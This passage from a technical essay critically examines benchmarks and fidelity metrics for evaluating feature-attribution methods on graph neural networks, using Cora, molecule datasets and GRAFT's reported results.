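which is 0.76 at $\sigma = 0.05$. At $\sigma = 0.40$ it is only 0.20, so the feature is then weak evidence. The network also sees the neighbours, though. If a paper and its four neighbours all belong to the same class and all five have the feature, the probability at $\sigma = 0.40$ rises to 0.56.

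Sahoo and Mishra tried five noise levels from 0.05 to 0.40 on Cora with a GCN, and report that the feature stayed in the top 20 at every level. At the lowest level, they also tried four target classes, and the feature ranked first each time.

The result at high noise is less impressive than it looks, because the injected feature still occurs in 60% of the target class at $\sigma = 0.40$, which is probably more than almost any real word. GRAFT averages over ten papers, and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives a word a score of zero in papers that lack it. If a word that occurs in a fifth of the class got the same score as the injected feature wherever each is present, the injected feature's average would be three times as high as the word's at $\sigma = 0.40$ and almost five times as high at $\sigma = 0.05$.

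Running GRAFT on the same network before training would measure this head start and takes little compute. The weights are random at that point, so the network has learned nothing about the feature, but I would still expect the feature to rank high.

 

### What the injection test misses

A frequency baseline, which ranks features by how common they are in a class without using the network, would also find the injected feature. Sahoo and Mishra concede this, although they introduce the experiment as a way to tell the features a network uses from those that are merely frequent. They reply that gradients also confirm the network is using the feature. A non-zero Integrated Gradients score does require the output to depend on the feature somewhere along the integration path. But the test scores only the feature's rank, and the frequency baseline would give it the same rank.

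The missing control is a correlated feature that the network ignores. A tester could add the same column but hold its first-layer weights at zero during training, so the output can't depend on it. The frequency baseline would still rank the column first, while a faithful method should rank it last. Gradient methods pass this control automatically, so a harder version would train several networks with different penalties on the column's weights. The tester would then shuffle the column, record how much accuracy each network loses, and check that the feature ranks higher in networks that lose more. Sahoo and Mishra don't report how much their networks relied on the injected feature, so it's unclear whether second place on Actor was too low or about right.

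Reversing the injection would be just as useful. Suppose the feature is present in 5% of the target class and 95% of every other class. It carries as much information as before, but now its absence indicates the class. In 60% of random draws of ten papers from the target class, none would have the feature, and GRAFT would give it a score of zero for that class however heavily the network relied on it.

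The table of ranks shows a milder form of this problem. The injected feature appears in the lists of 29 of the 44 non-target classes (66%), though only 5% of nodes in those classes have it. Sahoo and Mishra attribute this to the network relying on the feature beyond the target class. That is reasonable, since the feature's presence is evidence against every other class. But ten random nodes from such a class would include at least one with the feature only 40% of the time, which suggests that GRAFT's tendency to select unusual nodes picks out the few that have it. Because GRAFT averages absolute values, an auditor reading one of these lists can't tell that the feature counts against the class.

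Finally, the test checks only the injected feature's rank, so a method could rank it first and still order the 1,433 real words badly. The injected feature also has no near-synonyms and doesn't depend on a paper's other words, whereas a real artefact such as an author's name would correlate with that author's favourite topics and citations.

The idea of planting a misleading correlation is older than GRAFT. Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues did this with molecules in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (2020). One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers (2020) called the test novel and convincing, because a faithful method should expose a model that is "right for the wrong reasons".

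### Writing the rule into the network

A tester who sets a network's weights by hand knows which features it uses. On Cora, the tester could write a network that counts the words "reward" and "policy" in a paper and its neighbours, and predicts reinforcement learning if the count is at least two. Every other word gets a weight of zero, so it cannot affect the prediction. The words and citations are still real data.

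*A True-to-the-Model Axiomatic Benchmark for Graph-Based Explainers* (Monti, Bajardi and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to node features. Its classifiers follow explicit rules, so the features that can change a node's class are known in advance, and the benchmark tests whether an explanation method finds them. Of the benchmarks with known rules, it is the most relevant to feature attribution.

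In its successor, *A True-to-the-Model Benchmark for Edge-level Attributions of GNN Explainers*, Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson (2025) test whether methods find the links that matter to a network for node classification. They found that methods often rank unimportant links as important, and that some produce numerically unstable scores. As remedies, they propose correcting the ranking afterwards and rescaling the network's weights. The second remedy suggests that some failures depend on how the weights encode the rule, not only on the rule itself. The benchmark has no reference answer for features.

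Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) built *WOMBAT*, the newest of these benchmarks, for molecules. They set the weights of 14 networks by hand so that each detects one chemical pattern, and checked the networks on millions of molecules from the PubChem database. The correct answer is again part of the graph, here a group of atoms.

If we know the rule, we know which features matter, but not how much credit each should get. Suppose a network outputs 1 if a paper contains "reward" or "policy", computed as $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, and a paper contains both. The gradient is zero for both words, because the output is flat at that point. Integrated Gradients gives each word ½. Deleting either word alone doesn't change the output, but deleting both changes it from 1 to 0. A benchmark that counts a feature as important only if removing it alone changes the output would therefore include neither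 word. It is safer to test whether the method ranks both words above all the others, without scoring how it splits credit between them.

Matuszek and colleagues also built a network that reliably detects its pattern but makes Integrated Gradients spread the attribution across the whole molecule. A small function, which is not theirs, shows how something like this can happen. Let $x_1$ stand for "reward", $x_2$ for "network", and let the output be

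$$f(x) = x_1 + 6\,x_1(1-x_1)\,x_2$$

In every real paper $x_1$ is 0 or 1, so the second term vanishes and the output is simply $x_1$. The word "network" never makes any difference. But Integrated Gradients moves from the zero baseline to the paper through fractional values, where the second term isn't zero. For a paper that contains both words, the scores are

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = \int_0^1 \big(1 + 6(1-2\alpha)\alpha\big)\,d\alpha = 0, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = \int_0^1 6\alpha(1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = 1$$

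All the credit goes to the word that has no effect on the output for any real paper, and the scores still add up to the full output. An auditor wants to know about real papers, in which a word is either present or absent. The scores arguably describe the function accurately along that path, but the path includes fractional word values that no paper has.

It is unclear how often trained networks behave like this. They could, because training on word counts of 0 and 1 doesn't directly constrain what the network does in between, but the bad cases had to be designed on purpose. A hand-written network has a few large weights, while a trained one spreads its evidence over hundreds of words. A method that does well on hand-written networks may therefore still do badly on trained ones, so failing on a simple, ordinary rule is more informative than passing.

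### Answers from chemistry

The molecule benchmarks use a trained network and take the correct answer from the rule that generated the labels. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues label a molecule by whether it contains certain groups of atoms, such as a benzene ring, or both a fluoride and a carbonyl group (a carbon atom double-bonded to an oxygen atom). A program can find those atoms in any molecule, so nobody has to mark them by hand.

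Their data make it hard for a network to perform well by learning only half the rule. For a rule that requires two groups, they use 1,200 molecules with both, 1,200 with only the first, 1,200 with only the second and 1,200 with neither. If the groups are fluoride and carbonyl, a network that detected only fluoride would misclassify every molecule that has fluoride but no carbonyl, and its accuracy would be 75%. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues tried 195 configurations per architecture and task, and evaluated attributions on the best tenth, all of which performed above 95%.

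Integrated Gradients and class activation mapping (CAM), which multiplies each atom's final representation by the output weights, agreed best with the reference answers. The benchmark paper recommends CAM first, with Integrated Gradients as the substitute. But CAM can't do feature attribution, because it starts from representations that message passing has already mixed and so gives only one score per atom.

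Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues wanted a baseline for Integrated Gradients on which the network is undecided, so they added blank copies of some molecules to the training data, with every atom "unspecified" and labels assigned by coin toss. This is a good remedy for the baseline problem, and a tester could do the same on Cora by adding papers with no words. However, it means that the good result for Integrated Gradients comes from networks trained to suit the method.

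The reference answers consist of atoms because a rule such as "contains a benzene ring" concerns how atoms are arranged. An atom's only non-zero feature is its type, so a method that has chosen an atom has no feature left to choose. In Cora, by contrast, the tester already knows which paper to explain and wants to know which of its words mattered.

Of these tasks, predicting solubility comes closest to having a correct answer about features. The Crippen model, an empirical formula from chemistry, gives each type of atom a weight and adds up the weights, and a correct attribution should reproduce their order. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues admit that a network could predict the total in another way, but consider this unlikely because the networks were accurate. However, accuracy is weak evidence that a network learned the formula's weights. For example, if two types of atom always occur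 in equal numbers and the formula gives them weights of +0.3 and −0.5, a network that swaps the two weights still predicts every total correctly but reverses their order. One NeurIPS reviewer asked why agreement on this task was low for every method and architecture. Either different learned weights or poor attribution methods would explain this.

Molecules that lack the group are a separate problem because no atoms stand out as the reason for the label. For these molecules, *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025), another chemical benchmark, checks that the explanation contains no irrelevant outliers, so a uniform attribution passes and one that singles out an atom fails. This is sensible if the network responds only to complete groups. If it also responds to partial matches, such as a ring with one nitrogen atom, a faithful attribution would highlight that ring and score lower.

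### When the network learned another rule

The same thing can happen to an accurate network on a molecule that does contain the group. Suppose that in a dataset every oxygen atom with a double bond is attached to carbon. A network can then recognise a carbonyl group by the oxygen alone. In the task with fluoride and carbonyl, a faithful attribution gives a score of 1 to the fluorine and the oxygen and 0 to everything else, including the carbonyl carbon. Of the three atoms in the reference answer, two rank above every atom outside it and the third ties with those outside atoms, so the AUROC is ⅔ + ⅓ × ½ = 0.83. A method that wrongly credited the carbon as well would score 1.0.

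Consistent with this, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues found that agreement with the reference answer declined late in training, even without overfitting, and at a rate unrelated to how well the network generalised. The networks may have drifted towards shortcuts, or their later weights may have been harder for the methods to explain. Either way, good predictive performance doesn't guarantee that the reference answer describes the network.

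One remedy is to check the answer on the trained network. In *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Himmelhuber and colleagues (2021) did this for the planted houses and found that a triangle or a square led to the right prediction about as reliably as the whole house. They propose using as the reference the smallest pattern that makes a particular network predict a class with high confidence. In the carbonyl example, the search for this pattern should drop the carbon. The search takes extra computation, and several patterns may do equally well, in which case an evaluation should accept any of them.

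### Should an explanation match the model or the world?

These problems are part of a wider dispute about what a reference answer should describe. Nerini and colleagues argue in *Measuring What Matters* that an explanation must reflect the model's behaviour, because a model may have learned patterns other than the ones people expected. Their best argument is that an audit should reveal what the model relied on. If a bank's network rejects clients because of an error in the data, an explanation that lists sensible financial reasons hides that error, and a benchmark that rewards agreement with such reasons favours methods that hide it. Their own scores need no reference answer, so they also work on unannotated private data.

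The case for taking the correct answer from existing knowledge, such as a chemical rule, is mainly practical. Without that reference, the tester has to alter the input and interpret how the network's output changes, which requires assumptions about what a missing feature means. If the data are balanced and the network is almost always right, it has few ways to succeed without the rule, so the features the rule identifies are likely to be close to the ones the network uses. A chemist may also care more about the molecule than about the network, and would reasonably prefer a method that has recovered known chemistry before.

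Nerini and colleagues are right that a feature attribution is a statement about a trained network. Agreement with answers from the world is still informative if the method doesn't simply highlight the same atoms regardless of the network. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues checked for this by running the methods on untrained networks, where agreement fell to the level of chance. Disagreement is much harder to interpret because, as Matuszek and colleagues point out, we can't tell from an unexpected attribution alone whether the method failed or the network learned a shortcut.

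*BAGEL* (Rathee, Anand and colleagues, 2022) scores faithfulness, correctness and plausibility separately instead of choosing between them, and also scores how short the explanations are. This is a reasonable way to report results as long as nobody averages the scores. In an average, higher plausibility could offset the lower faithfulness of a method that hides a network's mistakes.

The dispute matters less in practice for word features, because no natural rule determines which words make a paper "theory". On a citation graph, correct answers must therefore come from an injected feature or a hand-written rule. Injecting a feature requires retraining the network and gives a correct answer for only that feature's column. A hand-written rule gives correct answers for every column, but only for an untrained network.

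## Scoring an attribution by removing or keeping features

Testers also score a ranking by changing the input and running the network again, because neither an injected feature nor a hand-written rule can score a whole ranking on a trained network. If the top-ranked words matter, the output should change when the tester removes them and stay about the same when the tester keeps only them. This test requires no reference answer, so it works on any graph. But the result depends heavily on what replaces a removed word, which nodes lose it, and how many words there were at first.

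### Two scores and a small example

Let $T$ be the set of top-ranked features, $x_{\setminus T}$ the input without them and $x_T$ the input with only them. If $p$ is the probability of the class that the network originally predicted, then

$$\text{removal score} = p(x) - p(x_{\setminus T}), \qquad \text{keep-only score} = p(x_T)$$

A good ranking gets high values on both. Testers average the scores over many nodes, and often use accuracy instead of probability.

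Suppose a paper contains the words "reward", "policy" and "network". A very simple model computes the probability that the paper is about reinforcement learning by starting at 0.1 and adding 0.4 for "reward", 0.3 for "policy" and 0.1 for "network", so the full paper gets 0.9.

| Top two words | Removal score | Keep-only score |
|---|---|---|
| reward, policy | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.8 |
| reward, network | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.6 |
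| policy, network | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.5 |

The keep-only score is always 0.1 higher than the removal score because this network only adds up its words, so the second test adds no information. When words interact, the difference between the two scores is no longer constant. If a network outputs 1 whenever a paper contains "reward" or "policy", and the paper contains both, then "reward" has a removal score of 0 and a keep-only score of 1. If the network requires both words, "reward" has a removal score of 1 and a keep-only score of 0.

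*GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) calls an explanation sufficient if it leads to the original prediction by itself, and necessary if removing it changes the prediction. In the example, "reward" is sufficient for the first network and necessary for the second.

### Fidelity− has opposite signs in different papers

Most papers write the removal score as fidelity+ and the keep-only score as fidelity−. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, defines both as differences from the original prediction, so a low fidelity− is good. Amara and colleagues keep this convention but count changed predictions:

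$$fid_+ = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big(\hat y_i^{\setminus T} = \hat y_i\big), \qquad fid_- = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big(\hat y_i^{T} = \hat y_i\big)$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the class predicted for node $i$ from the full input, and the superscripts mark the predictions after removing or keeping $T$. Their experiments concern edges, but the formulas also apply to features. A second version compares the predictions with the true labels and takes absolute values, so a removal that corrects a mistake counts as much as one that causes a mistake.

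Sahoo and Mishra use Fid⁻ to mean the accuracy that remains when only the top features are kept. A Fid⁻ of 0.79 is therefore good in GRAFT but would be very poor in *GraphFramEx*.

| Source | Symbol | What it measures | Good value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* | Fidelity+ | drop after removing the top features | high |
| *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* | Fidelity− | drop after keeping only those features | low |
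| Amara and colleagues | fid+ | share of predictions that change after removal | high |
| Amara and colleagues | fid− | share that change after keeping only the explanation | low (the results list 1 − fid−) |
| Sahoo and Mishra | Fid⁺ | drop in accuracy after removal | high |
| Sahoo and Mishra | Fid⁻ | accuracy with only the top features | high |

Some papers define a score one way and interpret it the opposite way in the same paragraph. *GInX-Eval* (2023) gives a keep-only score as the absolute change in probability, then describes explanations as more faithful the closer this number is to 1, even though a change close to 1 means that the explanation failed to preserve the prediction. A random baseline in the results table can show readers which direction is better, since a sensible method should score better than random.

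Amara and colleagues combine the two fidelity scores into a characterization score, which is a weighted harmonic mean:

$$charact = \frac{w_+ + w_-}{\dfrac{w_+}{fid_+} + \dfrac{w_-}{1 - fid_-}}$$

If removal changes 60% of predictions and keeping only the explanation preserves 90%, the score with equal weights is 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.72. If removal changes only 10%, the score is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.50. A good result on one test therefore can't make up for a very poor result on the other.

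The formula combines averages over nodes, which can be misleading. Suppose half of a method's explanations are sufficient but not necessary, and the other half necessary but not sufficient. Both averages and the characterization score are then 0.5, although no explanation has both properties. Reporting the share of nodes whose explanation passes both tests would be more informative.

Sign errors are especially harmful in the characterization score. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses this score but describes Fid+ as showing how well the important subgraph preserves the prediction, and Fid− as showing the effect of removing it. An explanation should score 0.9 if removing it changes 90% of predictions and keeping only it preserves 90%. Anyone who followed the paper's descriptions would instead enter 0.9 for both Fid+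 and Fid−, and get 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 1.0 = 0.18.

### What replaces a removed word

The usual way to remove a feature is to set its entry to zero. This makes sense on Cora, where zero stands for an absent word, but is less suitable for other features. A loan amount of zero doesn't mean that the amount is unknown, and using the average instead has no effect on a client whose loan is average. *GInX-Eval* notes the criticism that removal tests favour features whose values are far from the baseline. This does no harm in Cora, where every word that is present is the same distance from zero, but in PubMed it gives words with larger weights an advantage.

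Zeroing also can't test whether the absence of a word matters. If a network outputs 1 for "theory" unless the paper contains "experiment", then the absence of "experiment" is the whole reason for the prediction on a theory paper without that word. Yet setting the word's entry to zero changes nothing, because it is already zero. Input times gradient and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline also give absent words a score of zero, so they always miss the effect of a word's absence, and a removal test that uses zeros can't detect this.

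Shuffling a column among the nodes can insert words as well as delete them, but on sparse data it rarely inserts any. The test is then mostly equivalent to zeroing the column, with a little noise. For example, if a word occurs in 1.3% of papers, shuffling deletes it from almost every paper that has it and inserts it into about 1.3% of those that don't.

A third option is to copy the values from a real node of another class. If that node is an experimental paper, copying its entry for "experiment" changes the example network's output from 1 to 0. Each copied value is realistic on its own, but a paper with half its words from reinforcement learning and half from genetic algorithms may be unlike any real paper.

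### Which nodes, and how many features

Suppose a paper and its four neighbours all contain "reward", and a network predicts reinforcement learning if at least half of these five papers contain it. Deleting "reward" from the explained paper lowers the share from 100% to 80%, so the prediction stays the same. Deleting it from all five changes the prediction. Deleting it only from the explained paper therefore gives a removal score of zero to the only word the network uses. This will happen often on a homophilic graph, so low removal scores at the target node are weak evidence against a ranking.

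GRAFT's own test seems to have removed words from the neighbouring papers as well as from the paper being explained. With 20 random words kept, accuracy on Cora was 0.153, close to the class-averaged accuracy of 1/7 = 0.143 for a network that always predicts the same class. If the neighbours had kept their words, a GCN would still have classified many papers correctly. GRAFT scores only the explained paper's own words, so the test apparently also removed words that the method had not scored.

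The score also depends on the number of features. With GRAFT's lists for a GCN on Cora, the keep-only score rose from 0.584 with 5 words to 0.680 with 10 and 0.793 with 20. Two methods should therefore be compared only at the same list length, and preferably at several lengths.

A list of the top 20 words is too long for comparing attribution methods on a single Cora paper. The average paper contains about 18 words, and Integrated Gradients gives every absent word a score of zero, so the top 20 by absolute score will usually include every word in the paper and a few absent ones. Removing them leaves the paper with no words. The same happens with any other method that ranks all present words above absent ones, so these methods would all get the same score, however differently they ordered the words. Lists of one, three and five words would separate them better.

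### Eighteen words out of 1,433

*Rethinking GNNs and Missing Features* (Ferrini, Lachi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 98.73% of the entries in Cora's feature matrix are zero. The remaining 1.27% of 1,433 columns gives the figure of 18 words per paper (18.2 before rounding). The same calculation gives about 31 words for CiteSeer and 50 for PubMed.

If a tester zeroes 20 random columns of Cora, a paper loses 20 × 0.0127 = 0.25 words on average, and about 77% of papers lose none. A method could therefore easily beat random removal just by choosing words that the paper contains, without using any information about the network. A fairer control picks random words from those present in the paper, so that both rankings delete the same number of words. Removing random columns is also a harder control to beat on PubMed than on Cora, because 20 columns remove two words per paper on average.

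Ferrini and colleagues study the related problem of how well networks predict when some feature values are missing. On Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, every method they tested kept a high F1 score (a measure of classification quality) until 85–90% of the values were missing. *Beyond Sparse Benchmarks*, a 2025 version of this work, also notes that performance on such data degrades only slowly. Ferrini and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks make every model look robust. On sensor graphs, which had five to seven measurements per node and few zeros, performance fell much earlier.

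They also offer a theorem to explain this. For $n$ nodes with $d$ binary features, of which a share $s$ is zero and a share $\mu$ is missing at random, the change $\Delta$ in the information that the features carry about the labels satisfies

$$-\,n\,d\,\mu\,h(s) \;\le\; \Delta \;\le\; 0, \qquad h(s) = -s\log s - (1-s)\log(1-s)$$

The theorem can't explain why Cora is more robust than a graph with a few dense features. Ferrini and colleagues infer that sparse data lose little information, since $h(s)$ shrinks as $s$ approaches 1. But $h(s)$ is 0.098 bits for Cora, so with half the values missing the bound allows a loss of 1,433 × 0.5 × 0.098 = 70 bits per paper. A label with seven possible values carries at most 2.8 bits, so the theorem doesn't rule out losing all of it. For five binary features that are each present half the time, the bound is only 2.5 bits.

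Redundancy is a more likely explanation. With half the values missing at random, a paper still has nine words on average, and its four neighbours have another 36. Even with 90% missing, the five papers together have nine words, which may well be enough to choose among seven subjects.

This suggests that most deletions would cause only a small drop in accuracy on Cora, so a small drop in a removal test is weak evidence about the deleted words. The comparison isn't exact, because Ferrini and colleagues mostly trained their networks on data with values missing in the same way, whereas a removal test gives incomplete data to a network trained on complete data.

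Dense data can make targeted removal easier to detect. On Electric, a graph of 2,000 electrical sensors with five features each, Ferrini and colleagues compared deleting values at random with deleting them mainly from the columns most informative about the label. They measured performance as the area under the curve of F1 against the share of values missing. For a network given zeros in place of missing values, the area was 0.64 with random deletion and 0.45 with targeted deletion.

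### What the frequency baseline adds

A random ranking shows only that a method beats chance. Sahoo and Mishra also compare GRAFT with the most frequent words in each class:

| Top 20 words from | Cora, removal | Cora, keep-only | Coauthor-CS, removal | Coauthor-CS, keep-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAFT | 0.194 | 0.793 | 0.168 | 0.903 |
| Frequency | 0.189 | 0.773 | 0.206 | 0.924 |
| Random | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.057 | 0.068 |

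GRAFT barely beat a word count that ignores the network on Cora, and it did worse than the count on Coauthor-CS. One reason may be that removing frequent words deletes more text. Twenty words that each appear in a fifth of a class's papers average four per paper, so removing them deletes 16 times as much text as removing 20 random words. A method that found rarer words that the network relied on more could therefore lose this comparison. Deleting the same number of word occurrences for each list would remove the advantage of frequent words.

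Sahoo and Mishra reply that fidelity measures whether the data contain words that distinguish the classes, not what this particular network relies on. This understates what fidelity measures, since running the trained network on altered input does measure how that network responds. But their reply also implies that their fidelity scores can't support the claim that GRAFT is more faithful than counting words.

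The random removal scores are strangely high. Zeroing 20 of Coauthor-CS's 6,805 columns, or 0.3%, seems unlikely to lower accuracy by 5.7 points. Some of the drop probably comes from how the score was computed, for example from comparing accuracies that were averaged differently. The other removal scores may be inflated by the same amount, so their differences from the random score are safer to interpret than the scores themselves.

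The keep-only test may also leak the label. GRAFT makes a separate list for each class, and Sahoo and Mishra average the score over classes. If they score the nodes of each class with only that class's words, the choice of list reveals the label. For example, a theory paper that the network had mistaken for a neural networks paper would keep "bound" and "complexity" but lose "layer", and the network might then classify it correctly. This would help explain how 20 frequent words reached 0.924 on Coauthor-CS when the full network's accuracy was 0.920. Keeping the words from all the classes' lists at every node would prevent the leak.

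### Substitution from reference nodes

Nerini and colleagues replace features with values from real nodes. They choose the node most central to each class, called its medoid, and use the medoids of all classes except the predicted one as references. They then turn a method's attributions into one list with two entries per feature. One entry is the feature's score at the explained node, and the other is its highest score at any neighbour within the network's reach.

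They work down this list, replacing one entry at a time with the reference's value. For a neighbour entry, they pair the neighbours at random with nodes around the reference and replace the feature at every neighbour. They count how many substitutions it takes to change the predicted class, up to a limit of 100, and call the smallest count across the references effective compactness.

Pertinence compares the order of the substitutions with random orders. Let $C_{del}(k)$ be the network's output after $k$ substitutions in the method's order, and $C_{rand}(k)$ the output after $k$ in a random order. Then

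$$p = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\big[C_{del}(k) < C_{rand}(k)\big]$$

where $K$ is the method's effective compactness. Pertinence is the average of $p$ over the random orders and references. It measures how often the method's order lowers the output faster, but not by how much, so a tiny lead at every step gives a perfect score.

The results below are averages over two architectures (GCN and GAT) and three graphs for node classification, with 100 explained nodes per graph.

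| Method | Feature pertinence | Substitutions to change the class |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0.94 | 25.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.94 | 25.5 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 32.2 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.87 | 35.9 |
| Saliency | 0.61 | 50.3 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.61 | 66.8 |
| Deconvolution | 0.58 | 67.9 |
| GraphMask | 0.52 | 82.6 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output back through the network in proportion to each input's contribution. Deconvolution is another variant of backpropagation. GraphMask learns which messages between nodes are unnecessary.

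Nerini and colleagues recommend input times gradient as the default because it matches Integrated Gradients and is about 100 times faster. They attribute the success of gradient methods to direct access to the network's weights. But saliency uses the same gradients as input times gradient and scores only 0.61. Apart from how they treat signs, the two methods differ only in that input times gradient multiplies the gradient by the input, which gives absent features a score of zero.

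That step is very useful on these graphs. Besides Cora, they include BA-Shapes, where each node has one non-zero entry among 700. Two Cora papers with 18 words each differ in at most 36 of 1,433 columns, so substituting a random entry in the explained paper changes its value at most 2.5% of the time. If a method ranks the words present in the paper first, substituting those entries almost always changes their values. A useful control would also rank the present words first, but in random order. If this control scored 0.85, most of the gap between 0.61 and 0.94 would come from knowing which words are in the paper. Separate results for each graph would also help, because the third graph, GitHub, has 128 numerical features in this benchmark.

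The ranking within the top group is more informative, since GNNExplainer and relevance propagation also do well there. But the gap between 0.94 and 0.90 is smaller than the reported spreads of 0.06 and 0.10.

### Ties and poor reference nodes

Nerini and colleagues treat 0.5 as the score of a random ranking. This holds only if the two outputs never tie, because the formula counts a tie as a failure. If two random rankings tie at 40% of steps, each is ahead at 30%, so a random ranking scores 0.30. Ties are likely on sparse data, where many substitutions replace a zero with a zero. GraphMask's 0.52 could therefore be clearly better than random on some graphs, and a method that scores below 0.5 isn't necessarily worse than random.

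Nerini and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a correction to future work, but in their guidelines they still advise rejecting explanations that score below 0.5. Counting each tie as half a success would return the expected score of a random ranking to 0.5.

The reference nodes cause a different distortion, because a medoid represents its class poorly if the class contains distinct groups. On GitHub, for example, machine-learning developers might include an image group and a statistics group, and the medoid might be a statistician. A web developer whose profile is close to the image group would change class most easily by copying that group's attributes. The test copies the statistician's instead, and GitHub has only two classes, so no other reference is available. The output may then change erratically, and replacing features in a random order can lower it almost as quickly as following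 a faithful ranking. Using several references per class, including the one most similar to the explained node, would reduce this problem.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A network's output on an altered graph may change because the graph is unusual rather than because it lost important information. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) argues that both fidelity scores assume the network still predicts well on the remaining part of the graph, which often isn't true. *GInX-Eval* adds that the risk is greater for graphs than for other data because graphs are discrete.

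This objection is much stronger against keep-only scores with short lists than against small removals, because keeping a short list changes the input more. Deleting three words from an 18-word paper leaves a 15-word paper, and Cora probably has many of those. Keeping 20 columns for the whole graph leaves thousands of nearly blank papers that cite one another, and nothing in the training data looks like that.

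A control that randomly deletes the same number of words from those present also helps, because both altered papers are then equally short. If the attribution's deletions lower the output much more than the random ones, length alone can't be the reason. Some altered papers will still contain unusual combinations, such as "temporal" without "difference".

### Evidence that occurs twice

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) summarises an objection to the removal test by Faber and co-authors. If either of two patterns is enough for a class and a graph contains both, removing one doesn't change the output. The test then marks that pattern as unimportant although the network uses it. The same problem arises with the network that accepts "reward" or "policy".

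Removing words cumulatively solves part of the problem. If a ranking puts "reward" and "policy" first, the output stays at 1 after the first removal and drops to 0 after the second. If it puts "policy" tenth, the output drops only at the tenth removal. A tester can tell these rankings apart by plotting the output after each removal, but not by removing only the top word. The keep-only score also helps, because keeping "reward" alone preserves the prediction.

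The removal score is still not a reliable measure of single features, because a word with a score of zero may be useless or may have a substitute. Only removing the word together with others can distinguish the two cases. Testing all pairs of the 18 words in a paper takes 153 runs, which is feasible for a few papers. Testing for substitutes among the neighbours' words adds many more combinations.

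### Retraining as a remedy

To address the problem of unfamiliar inputs, a tester can retrain the network on the altered data. Rezaei, Dizaji and colleagues (2024) brought this approach from image recognition to graphs in *On Discprecncies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions*. They ranked the edges of each training graph with one of four explanation methods, kept only the highest-ranked edges, trained a new network on the reduced graphs and measured its accuracy on unaltered test graphs. They repeated this with the lowest-ranked edges, from which a network should learn little if the explanation method is good.

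Rezaei and colleagues draw a conclusion only if the new network is accurate. They reason that the edges it received must then have been predictive, and that the mismatch between altered training graphs and unaltered test graphs can't have done much harm, since the network generalised anyway. If the network is inaccurate, the edges may have been useless or the training may have failed for another reason.

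Across five graph-classification datasets, GNNExplainer's edges were no better than random ones, and no method was best in every case. Rezaei and colleagues conclude that retraining can't serve as a general benchmark, and recommend it only for assessing a method on a particular network, dataset and number of edges. They tested edges, so their GNNExplainer result doesn't apply to its feature scores, which did well in the benchmark by Nerini and colleagues.

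When a tester removes features, the edges remain, and a retrained network can still use them. This is why Navarro and colleagues' retrained networks reached 92% on Photo with only 37 random words. The reverse happened on molecules and enzymes, where nodes that had lost all their edges kept their features, so retrained networks could be accurate with very few edges.

A more basic limitation is that retraining produces a different network. Suppose "reward" and "policy" always occur together, and the original network used only "reward". If the tester deletes "reward" and retrains, the new network can learn to use "policy" instead and be just as accurate. The result suggests that "reward" was unimportant, although the original network depended on it. Retraining therefore suits feature selection but not auditing, because an auditor needs to know what the existing network does and often can't retrain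 it.

Testers who train their own networks can avoid some of this by preparing them for the removal test. Ferrini and colleagues add a second column for each feature that marks whether its value is missing, and train the network on incomplete data. The network then has a way to distinguish a word marked as missing from one that does not appear in the paper, and it has been trained on papers with deleted words. A tester could then mark words as missing instead of setting them to zero, without retraining for each ranking. The scores would describe this network, which may rely on more words than an ordinary one because any of them could be missing.

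## How the choice of datasets limits the conclusion

An attribution's score depends on the method, the network and the data, so it can change from one graph to the next for reasons unrelated to the method. Sahoo and Mishra report GRAFT's results for 13 graphs and four architectures, mostly as averages over five training runs with different random seeds. The results vary so much that someone who saw only three or four of these graphs could reach almost any conclusion about GRAFT.

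### GRAFT on 13 graphs

In the table below, chance is one divided by the number of classes. The keep-only and removal columns give the lowest and highest results among the four architectures, with 20 features per class. Stability is the average Jaccard index between the top-20 lists of networks trained with different seeds. Consensus is the share of a top-20 list that at least three of the four architectures select.

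| Graph | Chance | Keep-only | Removal | Stability | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.14 | 0.65–0.79 | 0.11–0.19 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| CiteSeer | 0.17 | 0.44–0.78 | 0.09–0.23 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| PubMed | 0.33 | 0.56–0.81 | 0.06–0.16 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Coauthor-CS | 0.07 | 0.64–0.90 | 0.12–0.17 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Coauthor-Physics | 0.20 | 0.50–0.82 | 0.06–0.13 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Amazon Computers | 0.10 | 0.11–0.54 | 0.09–0.31 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
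| Amazon Photo | 0.13 | 0.13–0.47 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Chameleon | 0.20 | 0.22–0.25 | 0.01–0.03 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Squirrel | 0.20 | 0.20–0.35 | 0.00–0.09 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Wisconsin | 0.20 | 0.24–0.44 | 0.18–0.32 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Cornell | 0.20 | 0.20–0.55 | 0.18–0.33 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Texas | 0.20 | 0.24–0.49 | 0.27–0.32 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
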